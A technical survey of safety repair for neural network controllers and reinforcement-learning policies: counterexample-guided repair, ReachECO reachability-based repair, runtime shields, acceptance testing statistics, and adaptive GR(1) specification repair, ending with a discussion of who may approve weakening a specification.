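Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study the loop that many repair methods share:

1. Run the verifier on the current network. If it finds no counterexample, stop.
2. Add the counterexample to a list.
3. Change the network so that it performs as well as possible while meeting the specification on every counterexample in the list.
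4. Return to step 1.

The list keeps old counterexamples because correcting a new failure could otherwise bring back an earlier one.

The analysis covers networks that make a single decision. For an input $x$, the output must have a robustness value $f$ of at least 0. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $J$ for its loss of performance, the problem is

$$\text{minimise}\quad J(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\text{net}_\theta(x)) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every permitted } x$$

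The permitted inputs are usually infinite in number, but step 3 considers only those in the list. If the loop stops, the network meets the condition for every permitted input. It is also the best network that meets it, because step 3 found the best one under fewer conditions, and adding conditions can't produce a better one. If step 3 finds only a local optimum, the result is a local optimum of the full problem.

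The repair loop can run forever even on a network with a single parameter $\theta$. Suppose the network's output is $\theta - x$ for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1. The output must never be negative, and the repair should keep $\theta$ as close to 0 as possible, so the correct answer is $\theta = 1$. Starting from $\theta = 0$, suppose the verifier returns the counterexample $x = 1/6$. The repair raises $\theta$ to 1/6, just enough to fix that input. The verifier then returns 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, with $x = 1/2 - 1/(N+2)$ in round $N$, and the repair raises $\theta$ to match each time. Every $x$ is a real counterexample, but $\theta$ never reaches 1/2.

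A verifier that returned the worst counterexample, $x = 1$, would end this repair in one round. A safety margin would also end it. If each repair raised $\theta$ to 0.01 above the latest counterexample, $\theta$ would grow by more than 0.01 per round, so the loop would stop within 100 rounds, with $\theta$ at most 0.01 too high.

Boetius and colleagues prove the following results. All rows except the last assume that the verifier returns the worst counterexample.

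| Model | Permitted inputs | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Output linear in the input | Bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | A range for each input | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded set | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded set | No |
| Any model, with arbitrary counterexamples | Any set | No |

For a linear model, the worst input is always a corner of the permitted region. A corner on the list can't fail again, so the loop stops after at most one round per corner, plus a final check. This limit can be large, since a box with 20 inputs has about a million corners. The same argument works for a single neuron, but not for a larger network, where the worst input can lie anywhere in the region and moves when the parameters change.

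Using arbitrary counterexamples caused no evident problems in practice. Boetius and colleagues repaired an image classifier, aircraft collision-avoidance networks and several smaller networks. On the aircraft and image networks, repair was usually faster with a verifier that stopped at the first counterexample than with one that looked for the worst. The repair often needed more rounds, but each round took less time. Repairing the image classifier was faster still when a falsifier supplied counterexamples until it found no more and the verifier then took over. The verifier often found counterexamples that the falsifier had missed, so the falsifier could not have replaced it.

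### Safety critics

Boetius and Leue adapt the loop to reinforcement learning, where a counterexample is a starting state and testing a changed policy on it means simulating a whole run. Gradient training would have to repeat the simulation after every small change. The gradients can also become extremely large, because the policy's later actions depend on the results of its earlier ones.

They therefore train a safety critic, a network that predicts the lowest robustness value in the run from a given start. The policy update then maximises expected return while keeping the critic's prediction at or above 0 for every listed counterexample.

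The critic can be wrong, so the method repairs it too. Suppose the run from one start has a robustness value of −0.3, but the critic predicts 0.1. The prediction already satisfies the condition, so the policy update may leave the failure uncorrected. Before each policy update, the method retrains the critic until it predicts a negative value for every listed start that still fails. The two updates alternate until simulated runs from all the listed starts are safe, and the verifier then searches for new counterexamples.

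This alternation can also go on forever. Once the policy changes, the critic trains on the new policy's failures and may forget those of the old one. The next update could then restore the old policy. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this.

A poor critic can't make the final policy unsafe, because repair ends only when the verifier proves the policy safe. But it can waste time or reduce return, since the method doesn't prevent it from misclassifying safe starting states as unsafe. The paper contains no experiments, so it's unknown how often the method finishes or how much return it preserves.

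### A braking example

The decisive mistake in a failing run may come many steps before the violation, so repairing the policy requires finding which action to change.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s. Its policy chooses an action every half second, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². The policy never brakes, so at successive decisions the car is 65, 55, 45, 35, 25, 15 and 5 metres from the obstacle, and it crashes after the last one. At speed $v$ with maximum braking $a$, the stopping distance is

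$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \cdot 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

Full braking from 45 metres stops the car 5 metres short of the obstacle, but from 35 metres the car still hits it at about 7 m/s. The repair therefore has to act at 45 metres, four decisions before the last one.

Kresse and colleagues designed their method, ReachECO, to find this earlier decision without knowing the formula. It starts at the last decision before the crash and looks for an action that keeps the car safe for one step. If there is none, it goes back one decision and looks for two safe steps, then three, and so on.

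At 5 metres the search fails, because the car travels 9.4 metres in the next half second even under full braking. At 15 metres it fails again, because two steps of braking take 17.5 metres. At 25 metres, three steps take 24.4 metres, so the search succeeds with 0.6 metres to spare. But the car is still moving at 12.5 m/s and crashes in the next step. ReachECO detects the crash when it checks the changed policy, and starts another round.

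| Round | Braking starts at | Steps searched | Distance left after the search | Speed at that point | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 m | 3 | 0.6 m | 12.5 m/s | Crash |
| 2 | 35 m | 5 | 0.6 m | 7.5 m/s | Crash |
| 3 | 45 m | 7 | 5.6 m | 2.5 m/s | The car stops 5 m short |

The repaired car never reaches 35 or 25 metres at full speed, so ReachECO removes the corrections for those states at the end.

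The repair would be much shorter if the program started with a list of irrecoverable states. It would detect that coasting from 45 metres leads to one of them, and would only have to find a better action for that step. ReachECO can also extend the list as it runs. If every action it may use in a state leads to states already on the list, it adds that state too.

### From single runs to boxes of states

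ReachECO covers all permitted starting states through reachability analysis, using boxes that give a range for each state variable. It requires a policy that divides the state space into finitely many cells and takes one fixed action in each, so the verifier can use the exact action for each cell and doesn't have to estimate the range of a network's outputs.

Kresse and colleagues use differentiable weightless controllers, which are networks of small lookup tables. Gradient descent can train them, and they translate exactly into a digital circuit. The repair works as follows:

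1. For each box of possible states, compute a box that contains every state the system could be in at the next decision, and another that contains everything it could pass through on the way. Split boxes at cell boundaries.
2. Check whether the system could touch the unsafe set on the way or arrive in a known irrecoverable state.
3. If so, search backwards in time as in the braking example. The actions found must keep every state in the box safe. If a box splits across several cells, the search may choose a different action for each part.
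4. Choose one action for each cell so that all the corrections found so far work together, and stay as close to the original policy as possible.
5. Resume the forward check at the earliest step that the changes affect.

The procedure ends when the check has covered the required number of steps. It can also end sooner, if all the boxes at one step lie inside those of the previous step. The system can then reach no new states, so the policy is safe for any number of steps.

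Corrections can conflict in step 4, because two failing runs may pass through the same cell. Suppose braking or steering left would save one run, but only steering left would save the other. ReachECO keeps all the successful options from each search, so it can choose left for both. If one run needed braking and the other needed steering, ReachECO would look for an earlier correction in one of them. It stops without a repair if the conflict remains at the start of the runs.

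To save time, the program merges boxes that fall in the same cell. The merged box may include states that no run reaches, which can cause a false alarm. So when a merged box fails, the program repeats the relevant part of the calculation without merging. If the failure disappears, it leaves merging off for that cell at that step.

The finished repair is a small circuit beside the original one. It detects when the state is in a repaired cell and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. In all other cells it adds zero, so the policy's actions there do not change.

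The repair resembles a shield, but its corrections are fixed before the policy runs, and the verifier has checked them together with the rest of the policy. The repaired controller needs no safety calculations during use.

### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove that any policy ReachECO returns is safe from every starting state in the chosen set, either for the stated number of steps or for unlimited time. This property, called soundness, depends on the computed boxes containing every state the modelled system can reach. In tasks with a goal, the proof covers each run only until it reaches the goal.

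ReachECO provably always stops, either with a safe policy or with the answer "unknown". Each failure produces a condition that the current policy breaks, which rules that policy out. Because there are finitely many cells and actions, there are finitely many policies to rule out. This argument doesn't apply to an ordinary neural network, because its parameters are continuous.

The termination theorem assumes a finite number of steps to check and a solver that always finds a way to combine the corrections if one exists. It doesn't guarantee that the repair will be short. One test task has 40,000 cells with up to nine possible actions each, so the number of possible policies has more than 38,000 digits.

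The third theorem concerns completeness. If any policy with the same cells and actions would pass the verifier's test, ReachECO finds one that does. The theorem doesn't cover safe policies that fail the test only because the boxes are too large. It also assumes that the search tries every action, which Kresse and colleagues describe as largely aspirational, but a narrower search is enough if it includes the actions of a policy that would pass.

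### Results on three control tasks

Kresse and colleagues tested nine controllers on three simulated tasks, and all nine ended with a proof of safety. One passed without any changes.

In the cruise-control task, a car must not hit the vehicle ahead, which drives at constant speed. In the docking task, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls from about 0.47 m/s at 130 metres from its target to 0.2 m/s at the docking point. In the third task, Car2D, a car must steer past two obstacles. The cruise-control row gives averages over five controllers, which were repaired using the exact boundary of the irrecoverable states.

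| Controller | Unsafe test runs before repair | Return before | Return after | Cells changed | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 24.6% | 2,434 | 3,861 | 91 | 2 seconds |
| Docking 1 | 0% | 3.066 | 3.066 | 5 | 15 minutes |
| Docking 2 | 0% | 2.994 | 2.994 | 0 | 23 minutes |
| Docking 3 | 24.1% | 3.003 | 3.060 | 3,309 | 65 minutes |
| Car2D | 0% | Not reported | Not reported | 39 | 42 seconds |

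Repair didn't lower the return of any controller for which returns were reported. In cruise control, the return rose almost entirely because the repaired controller avoided crashes, each of which carries a 2,000-point penalty. If 24.6% of runs earned −2,000 and the rest earned 3,861, the average would be about 2,420, close to the return before repair. As in most of Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's tests, the reward already discouraged the violations, so these results don't show how much return a controller must give up to be proved safe when the most rewarding behaviour is unsafe.

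Docking 1 and Car2D had no violations in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier rejected both. In Car2D, it found a possible collision after three steps. Some of the cells that ReachECO changed lay in regions that the test runs almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the danger there was real or came from boxes that were too large. For Docking 1, the changes may have been unnecessary, but they did not affect the average return.

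Knowing the irrecoverable states greatly reduced the running time. For cruise control with starting distances of up to 30 metres, repair and proof took 163 seconds on average without this knowledge. Learning the states during the repair reduced this to 29 seconds, and knowing the exact boundary reduced it to 3. At distances of up to 100 metres, the searches had to look 11 or more steps ahead, and trying 11 different actions at each step became infeasible. Trying only full braking solved the problem in 19 seconds. This shortcut requires knowing which action is safest, which is obvious for a car following another but not for most systems.

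Kresse and colleagues also fine-tuned the cruise-control policies on failures that a verifier found. This too produced a proof of safety when the method had the exact boundary, but it changed the action in 97% of states, compared with 8% for ReachECO, even though the fine-tuning data included 100,000 safe steps from the original policy meant to preserve its behaviour. Another method, STLGym, fine-tuned an ordinary neural network with a reward for keeping its distance, but none of its five training runs removed all collisions.

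A repair can affect few cells and still need a large circuit. In Docking 3, ReachECO changed fewer than 0.001% of the cells, but the patch was about 93% as large as the original controller. For Car2D, the patch was about 4% as large.

### What a proof covers

A proof applies only to the chosen set of starting states. For example, the verifier proved the Docking 2 controller safe without any changes, but the controller broke the speed limit in 4.4% of test runs that began on a circle 130 metres from the target. Those failures came from parts of the circle outside the verified set. The controller's training runs had also started on this circle, so these conditions were not unusual for it.

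The proof also applies only to the modelled system. The cruise-control model assumes that the vehicle ahead never changes speed, so the proof doesn't cover a lead vehicle that brakes suddenly. The model also allows braking at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, a car with such brakes needs a gap of 2 metres to avoid a collision. A car that can brake at only 8 m/s² needs 25 metres, so a policy proved safe in the model could make it crash.

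As with bounded model checking, a proof for a fixed number of steps doesn't cover longer runs. Kresse and colleagues avoid this problem in cruise control by proving safety for unlimited time, and in docking by following every run until the spacecraft docks, which takes more than 850 steps.

Some proofs check the state only at each decision. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 10 metres in half a second, so it could pass through a thin wall between two checks without the verifier detecting the collision. ReachECO also covers the motion between decisions.

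Finally, a proof depends on the program and the mathematics behind it. Kresse and colleagues disclose that generative AI tools helped them write their proofs and derive the formulas for the motion between decisions. They say they reviewed all the output. An error in those formulas could make the verifier accept an unsafe policy.

### Limits on scale

The ReachECO tasks have only two or four state variables. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more variables the most important future challenge. The docking controllers divide each of four variables into 162 intervals, which gives about 690 million cells. The same division of 12 variables would give more than $10^{26}$. ReachECO doesn't visit every cell, but the number that its boxes touch can also grow quickly.

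Verification alone is difficult at this size. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared their verifier, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. The problems had 2 to 12 state variables and ran for 10 to 50 steps. Of the eight specifications that appeared to hold, CLIPPER proved six, more than any other verifier. None of the verifiers could prove the specification for a drone with 12 state variables or for a docking spacecraft with four.

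Verification time depends on more than the number of variables. CLIPPER took half a second on a cruise-control problem with six variables and 865 seconds on a navigation problem with four. A repair loop that called the verifier 50 times on the navigation problem would spend 12 hours on verification alone.

The docking results suggest that the choice of controller also matters. Kresse and colleagues trained controllers with fixed actions in each cell, which let them obtain proofs for a larger set of starts and many more steps than the competition used. The competition's controller, an ordinary neural network, remained unproven. An engineer who expects to need a proof may therefore do better to choose a suitable kind of controller before training, though this doesn't help with a policy that already exists in another form.

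Faster hardware and better algorithms are extending what verifiers can check. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a verifier that divides the states into many small regions and checks them in parallel on graphics processors. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward calculations from the starting states with backward calculations. The most precise methods still scale poorly, according to the same paper.

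According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), this kind of reachability analysis works only for controllers with hundreds of neurons and is intractable for motion planners with millions. In the paper's method, a large network proposes a path and a small, verified controller follows it, so the verifier has to analyse only how the small controller behaves around that path.

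## Checking the repair and acting when it is not enough

A repaired policy has to pass new tests before anyone relies on it. Many repair methods only check the failures they were used to fix, and even a proof covers only the modelled system and the chosen initial states. If the tests find more failures, another round of repair may remove them. If it doesn't, the engineer can add a shield or reconsider the specification.

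### An acceptance procedure

The checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so that a bad repair fails early:

1. Rerun every known counterexample with the same starting state and physical parameters.
2. Search for new failures with a method that the repair did not use.
3. Retest starts from which the original policy was safe.
4. Measure the return of both policies on the same starts.
5. Record the conditions that the tests assumed.

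Rerunning the known counterexamples takes little time, and one failure is enough to reject the repair. If the environment is random, each starting state needs several runs, because a state that still fails 30% of the time passes a single run with probability 0.7 but ten in a row with probability 0.028.

The search for violations after a repair needs a different method from the earlier search, because the repair has already fitted the policy to the failures that the earlier method could find. If Bayesian optimisation found the counterexamples used in the repair, the engineer can then run random tests, and also a verifier if the system is small enough.

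An update can also make previously safe starting states unsafe, as some repairs of the mountain car did. This retest should include ordinary conditions unrelated to the original failure. Zhou and colleagues' naively repaired car steered out of its lane only after they removed the ice.

To compare returns, the engineer runs both policies from the same starts, with the same random events where possible, and subtracts the repaired policy's return from the original's in each pair. If the $n$ differences have mean $\bar{d}$ and standard deviation $s$, an approximate 95% interval for the return loss is

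$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose returns vary between starts with a standard deviation of 50, but the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 5. With 400 pairs, the interval extends about 0.5 points on either side of the mean difference. If each policy ran from its own 400 starts instead, the interval would extend about 7 points, and a loss of 2 points could go unnoticed.

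The engineer should decide beforehand how large a loss of reward is acceptable and check that the whole interval lies below it, because an interval that includes zero doesn't rule out a loss. The interval is unreliable when a repair changes only a few runs by a large amount. If one run in 1,000 loses 500 points, the average loss is 0.5 points, but a sample of 400 pairs has a 67% chance of containing no such run. The engineer should also total task reward and violation penalties separately, because a drop in penalties can hide a loss of task reward.

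The record of test conditions should cover the permitted starting states, the ranges of masses, speeds and noise, the length of the runs, the time between decisions, and the versions of the policy and simulator. Operators can then notice when a result no longer applies. For example, if the tests only covered carts of up to 1.2 kg, a load that takes the cart above that limit requires new tests.

### What a clean set of tests shows

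If each random test fails independently with probability $p$, all $n$ tests pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure probability were higher than $3/n$, $n$ tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, the failure probability is therefore below 1.5% after 200 tests without a failure, and below 0.01% after 30,000. A single failure among the $n$ tests raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

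Measuring a failure rate takes far more runs than showing that it is low. Goodall and Belardinelli use a standard inequality to work out how many runs give an estimate within $\epsilon$ of the true probability, with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

At 95% confidence, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the violation rate to within 0.01. If the aim is only to show that the rate is below 1%, 300 runs are enough, provided none of them contains a violation.

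The $3/n$ bound applies to the probability of violation averaged over the starting states that the tests sampled from. A specification that limits this probability for every starting state requires either separate evidence for each one or a proof. Test runs without violations, however many there are, cannot establish that a violation will never occur.

Choosing among several repairs after testing also weakens the bound. Suppose an engineer produces 20 candidate repairs, each with a failure rate of 1.5%, and keeps any that passes 200 tests. Each candidate passes with a probability of about 5%, but the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Running a fresh set of tests on the chosen candidate avoids this problem.

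A directed search of 200 runs does not give this kind of bound, because the formula multiplies the chances that independent draws miss the failures, and a directed search chooses each run based on earlier results. Suppose a policy fails from 10% of its starts, while the robustness value falls steadily towards a different corner of the space but never goes below zero there. The search could spend almost all its runs in that corner and find no failures, whereas 200 random tests would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of missing them all.

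### Adding a shield

If a safe action exists but the repaired policy still doesn't choose it, a shield can impose it. A shield can't help if the system starts in a state from which no choice of actions can prevent a violation.

Alshiekh and colleagues show how to build a shield for a water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The construction has four steps:

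1. Turn the specification into an automaton that tracks the valve rule and the water level.
2. Describe every way the level could change in a second automaton.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment picks the next level and the controller picks the valve setting. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
4. Remove every state from which the environment can force a violation. The states that remain form the winning region, and the shield permits only actions that keep the game inside it.

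The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second adds 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 could fill the tank. The valve may close only when the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can flow out before it may open again.

The model covers only what matters for safety, so it leaves out how much energy the heater uses, even though the controller is meant to save energy. The shield's guarantee holds only as long as the tank behaves as modelled. If water ever flows in faster than 2 litres per second, the controller automatically wins the game, and the shield permits every action from then on.

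A shield also works for a controller whose network the engineer cannot change, such as a supplier's proprietary product. But it adds computing time and memory, and may override safe actions. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of shield on eight control systems. The neural policies violated their specifications in an average of 79 of 1,000 runs per system without a shield, and in none with either kind of shield. If the runs were independent random draws, the failure rate for each shielded system is below about 0.3%.

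VRL's older shields predict the next state and evaluate a fourth-degree polynomial to judge whether that state is safe. The shields of Shi and colleagues compare the network's command with that of a simple linear controller and replace it if the two differ by more than a threshold. For a quadcopter with angle $\eta$ and angular speed $\omega$, the linear command is $-0.48\eta - 1.29\omega$ and the threshold is 0.59. VRL's shields added 2.2 times as much computing time and 3.9 times as much memory use as those of Shi and colleagues, and intervened 1.5 times as often.

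Shi and colleagues verify that the linear controller is safe when it runs alone in an estimated model of the system. But they set the threshold by counting violations in test runs, so the verification does not by itself cover the network commands that the shield lets through.

### Why a policy keeps proposing blocked actions

Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG is a shield for specifications that allow a violation with probability at most $\epsilon$. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to make violations as unlikely as possible. At step $t$, the shield allows the task policy's action only if the probability of a violation would stay below an allowance $\epsilon_t$ with the backup policy taking over afterwards. Otherwise, the backup policy acts immediately. The allowances for all steps add up to at most $\epsilon$.

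A policy behind a shield like this can get stuck proposing an action that the shield blocks. Suppose the shield's early risk estimates are poor, and it lets the policy take a dangerous shortcut several times. The program records a value of 9 for the shortcut and 5 for the safe route. Later the shield improves, blocks the shortcut and takes the safe route instead. If the program updates only the value of the action it carried out, the shortcut keeps its value of 9, and the policy proposes it every time.

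An earlier method, Recovery RL, credits the proposed action with the result of the action that replaces it. The shortcut's value then settles at 5, the same as the safe route's, so training still does not steer the policy away from proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this, but the shield must then stay on after training.

RECREG instead sets the value of a blocked action to 0. If rewards are never negative, no permitted action can have a lower value, so the policy learns to propose the safe route. With negative rewards, such as a penalty for each step, a blocked action could have a higher value than a safe one.

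In tests on small environments, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, and most of the cases where it fell short had larger state spaces. The table compares the version of RECREG that knows the transition probabilities with ProbShield, an earlier shield that also needs them.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: return; safety | ProbShield: return; safety |
|---|---|---|---|
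| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4; 0.951 | −26.0; 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00; 1.000 | 0.93; 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3; 0.997 | 19.0; 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995; 0.997 | 0.966; 0.993 |

RECREG earned more on every task. Each method fell just short of the required safety once, by no more than the reported margin of error. The returns for media streaming are negative, so RECREG's convergence theorem doesn't cover that task unless the program shifted the rewards during training.

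The safety theorem also has a gap. It states that the total probability of a violation stays within $\epsilon$ if the backup alone would stay within it from the start, but the proof omits the risk from the backup's actions before the task policy first acts. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and every possible first action has a 0.049 chance of causing a violation. The shield gives the first step to the backup, which incurs that risk. The task policy can then use almost the entire allowance of 0.05, bringing the total to about 0.097. Subtracting the backup's initial risk from the allowance would close the gap.

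RECREG can estimate unknown transition probabilities, but its guarantee then requires a lot of data. The required number of visits to each state and action grows with $(H/\epsilon')^2\,|S|$, where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger must become apparent, $\epsilon'$ is smaller than the allowance per step, and $|S|$ is the number of states. With 100 states, $H = 10$ and $\epsilon' = 0.001$, this expression equals 10 billion.

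### Changing the specification when its assumptions fail

Sometimes the failures come from a wrong assumption about the environment. GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a type of temporal-logic specification that states such assumptions openly:

$$\Big(\theta^e \wedge G\rho^e \wedge \bigwedge_i GF J_i^e\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\theta^s \wedge G\rho^s \wedge \bigwedge_i GF J_i^s\Big)$$

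The left side contains the assumptions about the environment ($e$), and the right side contains what the system ($s$) must guarantee. On each side, $\theta$ describes the initial state, $\rho$ must hold at every step, and each $J_i$ must come true again and again. The specification is realisable if some controller can meet the guarantees in every environment that meets the assumptions. A program can build such a controller in polynomial time, whereas for unrestricted temporal logic the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

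If an assumption turns out to be false, the left side of the formula is false, so the formula holds whatever the system does. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore monitor the assumptions while the policy runs. When one fails, their program repairs the specification without human involvement. It weakens the assumptions to allow what it has just observed, weakens the guarantees too if they are no longer realisable, and then builds a new shield.

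A mine pump is one example. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two guarantees contradict each other. The repaired specification requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

The other example is the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a version where the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step under water. In the test, consumption doubled once the supply had fallen from 64 units to 48. A shield built for the slower rate lets the submarine go too deep to surface in time.

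In the published log of a repair, the program removes the assumption that the consumption rate stays the same at that oxygen level. It then finds the guarantees unrealisable and deletes the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of the four depth levels. The oxygen needed for each trip supports these deletions. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, and the full specification treats the faster consumption as permanent once it begins. A round trip to the third level, at depth 68, would take 34 steps and 68 units of oxygen, more than the tank holds. A round trip to the second level, at depth 44, takes only 44 units.

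The results are averages over five training runs with 20 test episodes each. An episode counts as a "success" if the submarine never ran out of oxygen, whether or not it rescued any divers.

| Method | Reward in training | Reward in test | Success in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 142 | 0 | 0% |
| Naive shield, based on the oxygen level alone | 377 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Static shield, original specification | 224 | 0 | 0% |
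| Static shield, repaired specification | 262 | 75.6 | 100% |
| Adaptive shield | 225 | 58.8 | 100% |
| CPO | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 20 | 22.5 | 100% |

The adaptive shield did about as well as the static shield that had the repaired specification from the start. By the $3/n$ rule, 100 episodes without a failure put the failure rate below about 3%. The adaptive shield's average reward was 36 points higher than that of constrained training with the Lagrangian method, but the standard errors are 20 and 12 points respectively, so the gap could be due to chance.

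On the mine pump, the adaptive shield met the repaired guarantees in every test. CPO and the Lagrangian method met them in only 1% of tests, although both had complied fully in training, where high water and methane never coincided. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also complied every time, but its reward was −1,018, compared with −765 for the policy with the adaptive shield.

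Monitoring can't catch every false assumption. One version of the mine-pump specification assumes that the methane will always eventually clear for two steps in a row. However long the methane has lasted, it might still clear later, so the monitor can only issue a warning.

### Making the specification more precise

A policy can also fail because its specification gives too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) considers tasks made up of stages such as "reach this region without leaving that one". In one example, an agent must cross a nine-room building to a goal by way of a middle region, part of which is a trap it can't leave. An agent that enters the trap still completes the first stage, so the reward for that stage gives it no reason to avoid the trap.

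The AutoSpec program compares the positions in the middle region from which runs reached the goal with those from which runs failed, then shrinks the region to exclude the trap. In a separate test, the goal region included a blocked room, and shrinking that region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. AutoSpec can also enlarge the forbidden area, add a waypoint, or add a route through regions already in the specification.

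Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. Refinement therefore cannot make a failing run pass, though it may rule out some acceptable behaviour.

AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. In a task with 100 rooms, it raised one training algorithm's success rate from almost 0 to about 60%, still far below the target of 99%. A second algorithm spread its exploration so thinly that it never completed some stages, so AutoSpec could not improve its results. In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, success rose from about 20% to 60%, while average computing time rose from 240 to 390 seconds.

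### Who may weaken a specification

Repairing a policy, adding a shield and making a specification more precise all leave the standard unchanged, and tests or proofs can show whether a repaired policy meets it. Weakening a guarantee lowers the standard, but weakening an assumption raises it because the controller must then handle more environments.

Whoever is accountable for the resulting harm should decide whether to weaken a guarantee, after hearing from the people exposed to that harm. For a mine, that would be the operator, within any regulator's limits. The engineers who repaired the policy can explain what is achievable, but they shouldn't approve the change alone, because weakening the rule would let their own work pass.

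The mine pump shows why a program can't make this decision by logic alone. Weakening either guarantee would have resolved the contradiction. Georgescu and colleagues kept the methane rule because they assumed that pumping in methane is highly dangerous. The operators of a mine with an explosion-proof pump and people working below the water line might weaken the methane rule instead. Likewise, deleting two rescue goals loses points in Seaquest, but on a real rescue vessel it would mean abandoning people at those depths.

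A repair during operation leaves no time for discussion, so the responsible person can decide in advance which guarantees the program may weaken, in what order, and which it must never change. Without such a list, Georgescu and colleagues' procedure tries smaller changes first but can remove any guarantee, including a safety rule. Suppose the submarine were at depth 64 with 48 units of oxygen when consumption rose to four units per step. Surfacing would take 16 steps and 64 units of oxygen, so no realisable specification could keep the oxygen rule. If the approved list contains no change that works, the system should raise an alarm and switch to an emergency procedure agreed beforehand.

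Whoever approves a weaker rule should record the old and new wording, the reason for the change, and the test runs whose results change. Reporting failure rates under both versions shows whether a drop in failures comes from the weaker rule or from a better policy. Correcting a plain error, such as the cart-pole rule that counts a balanced pole as a failure, needs the same approval, because people can easily mistake an inconvenient rule for a wrong one.
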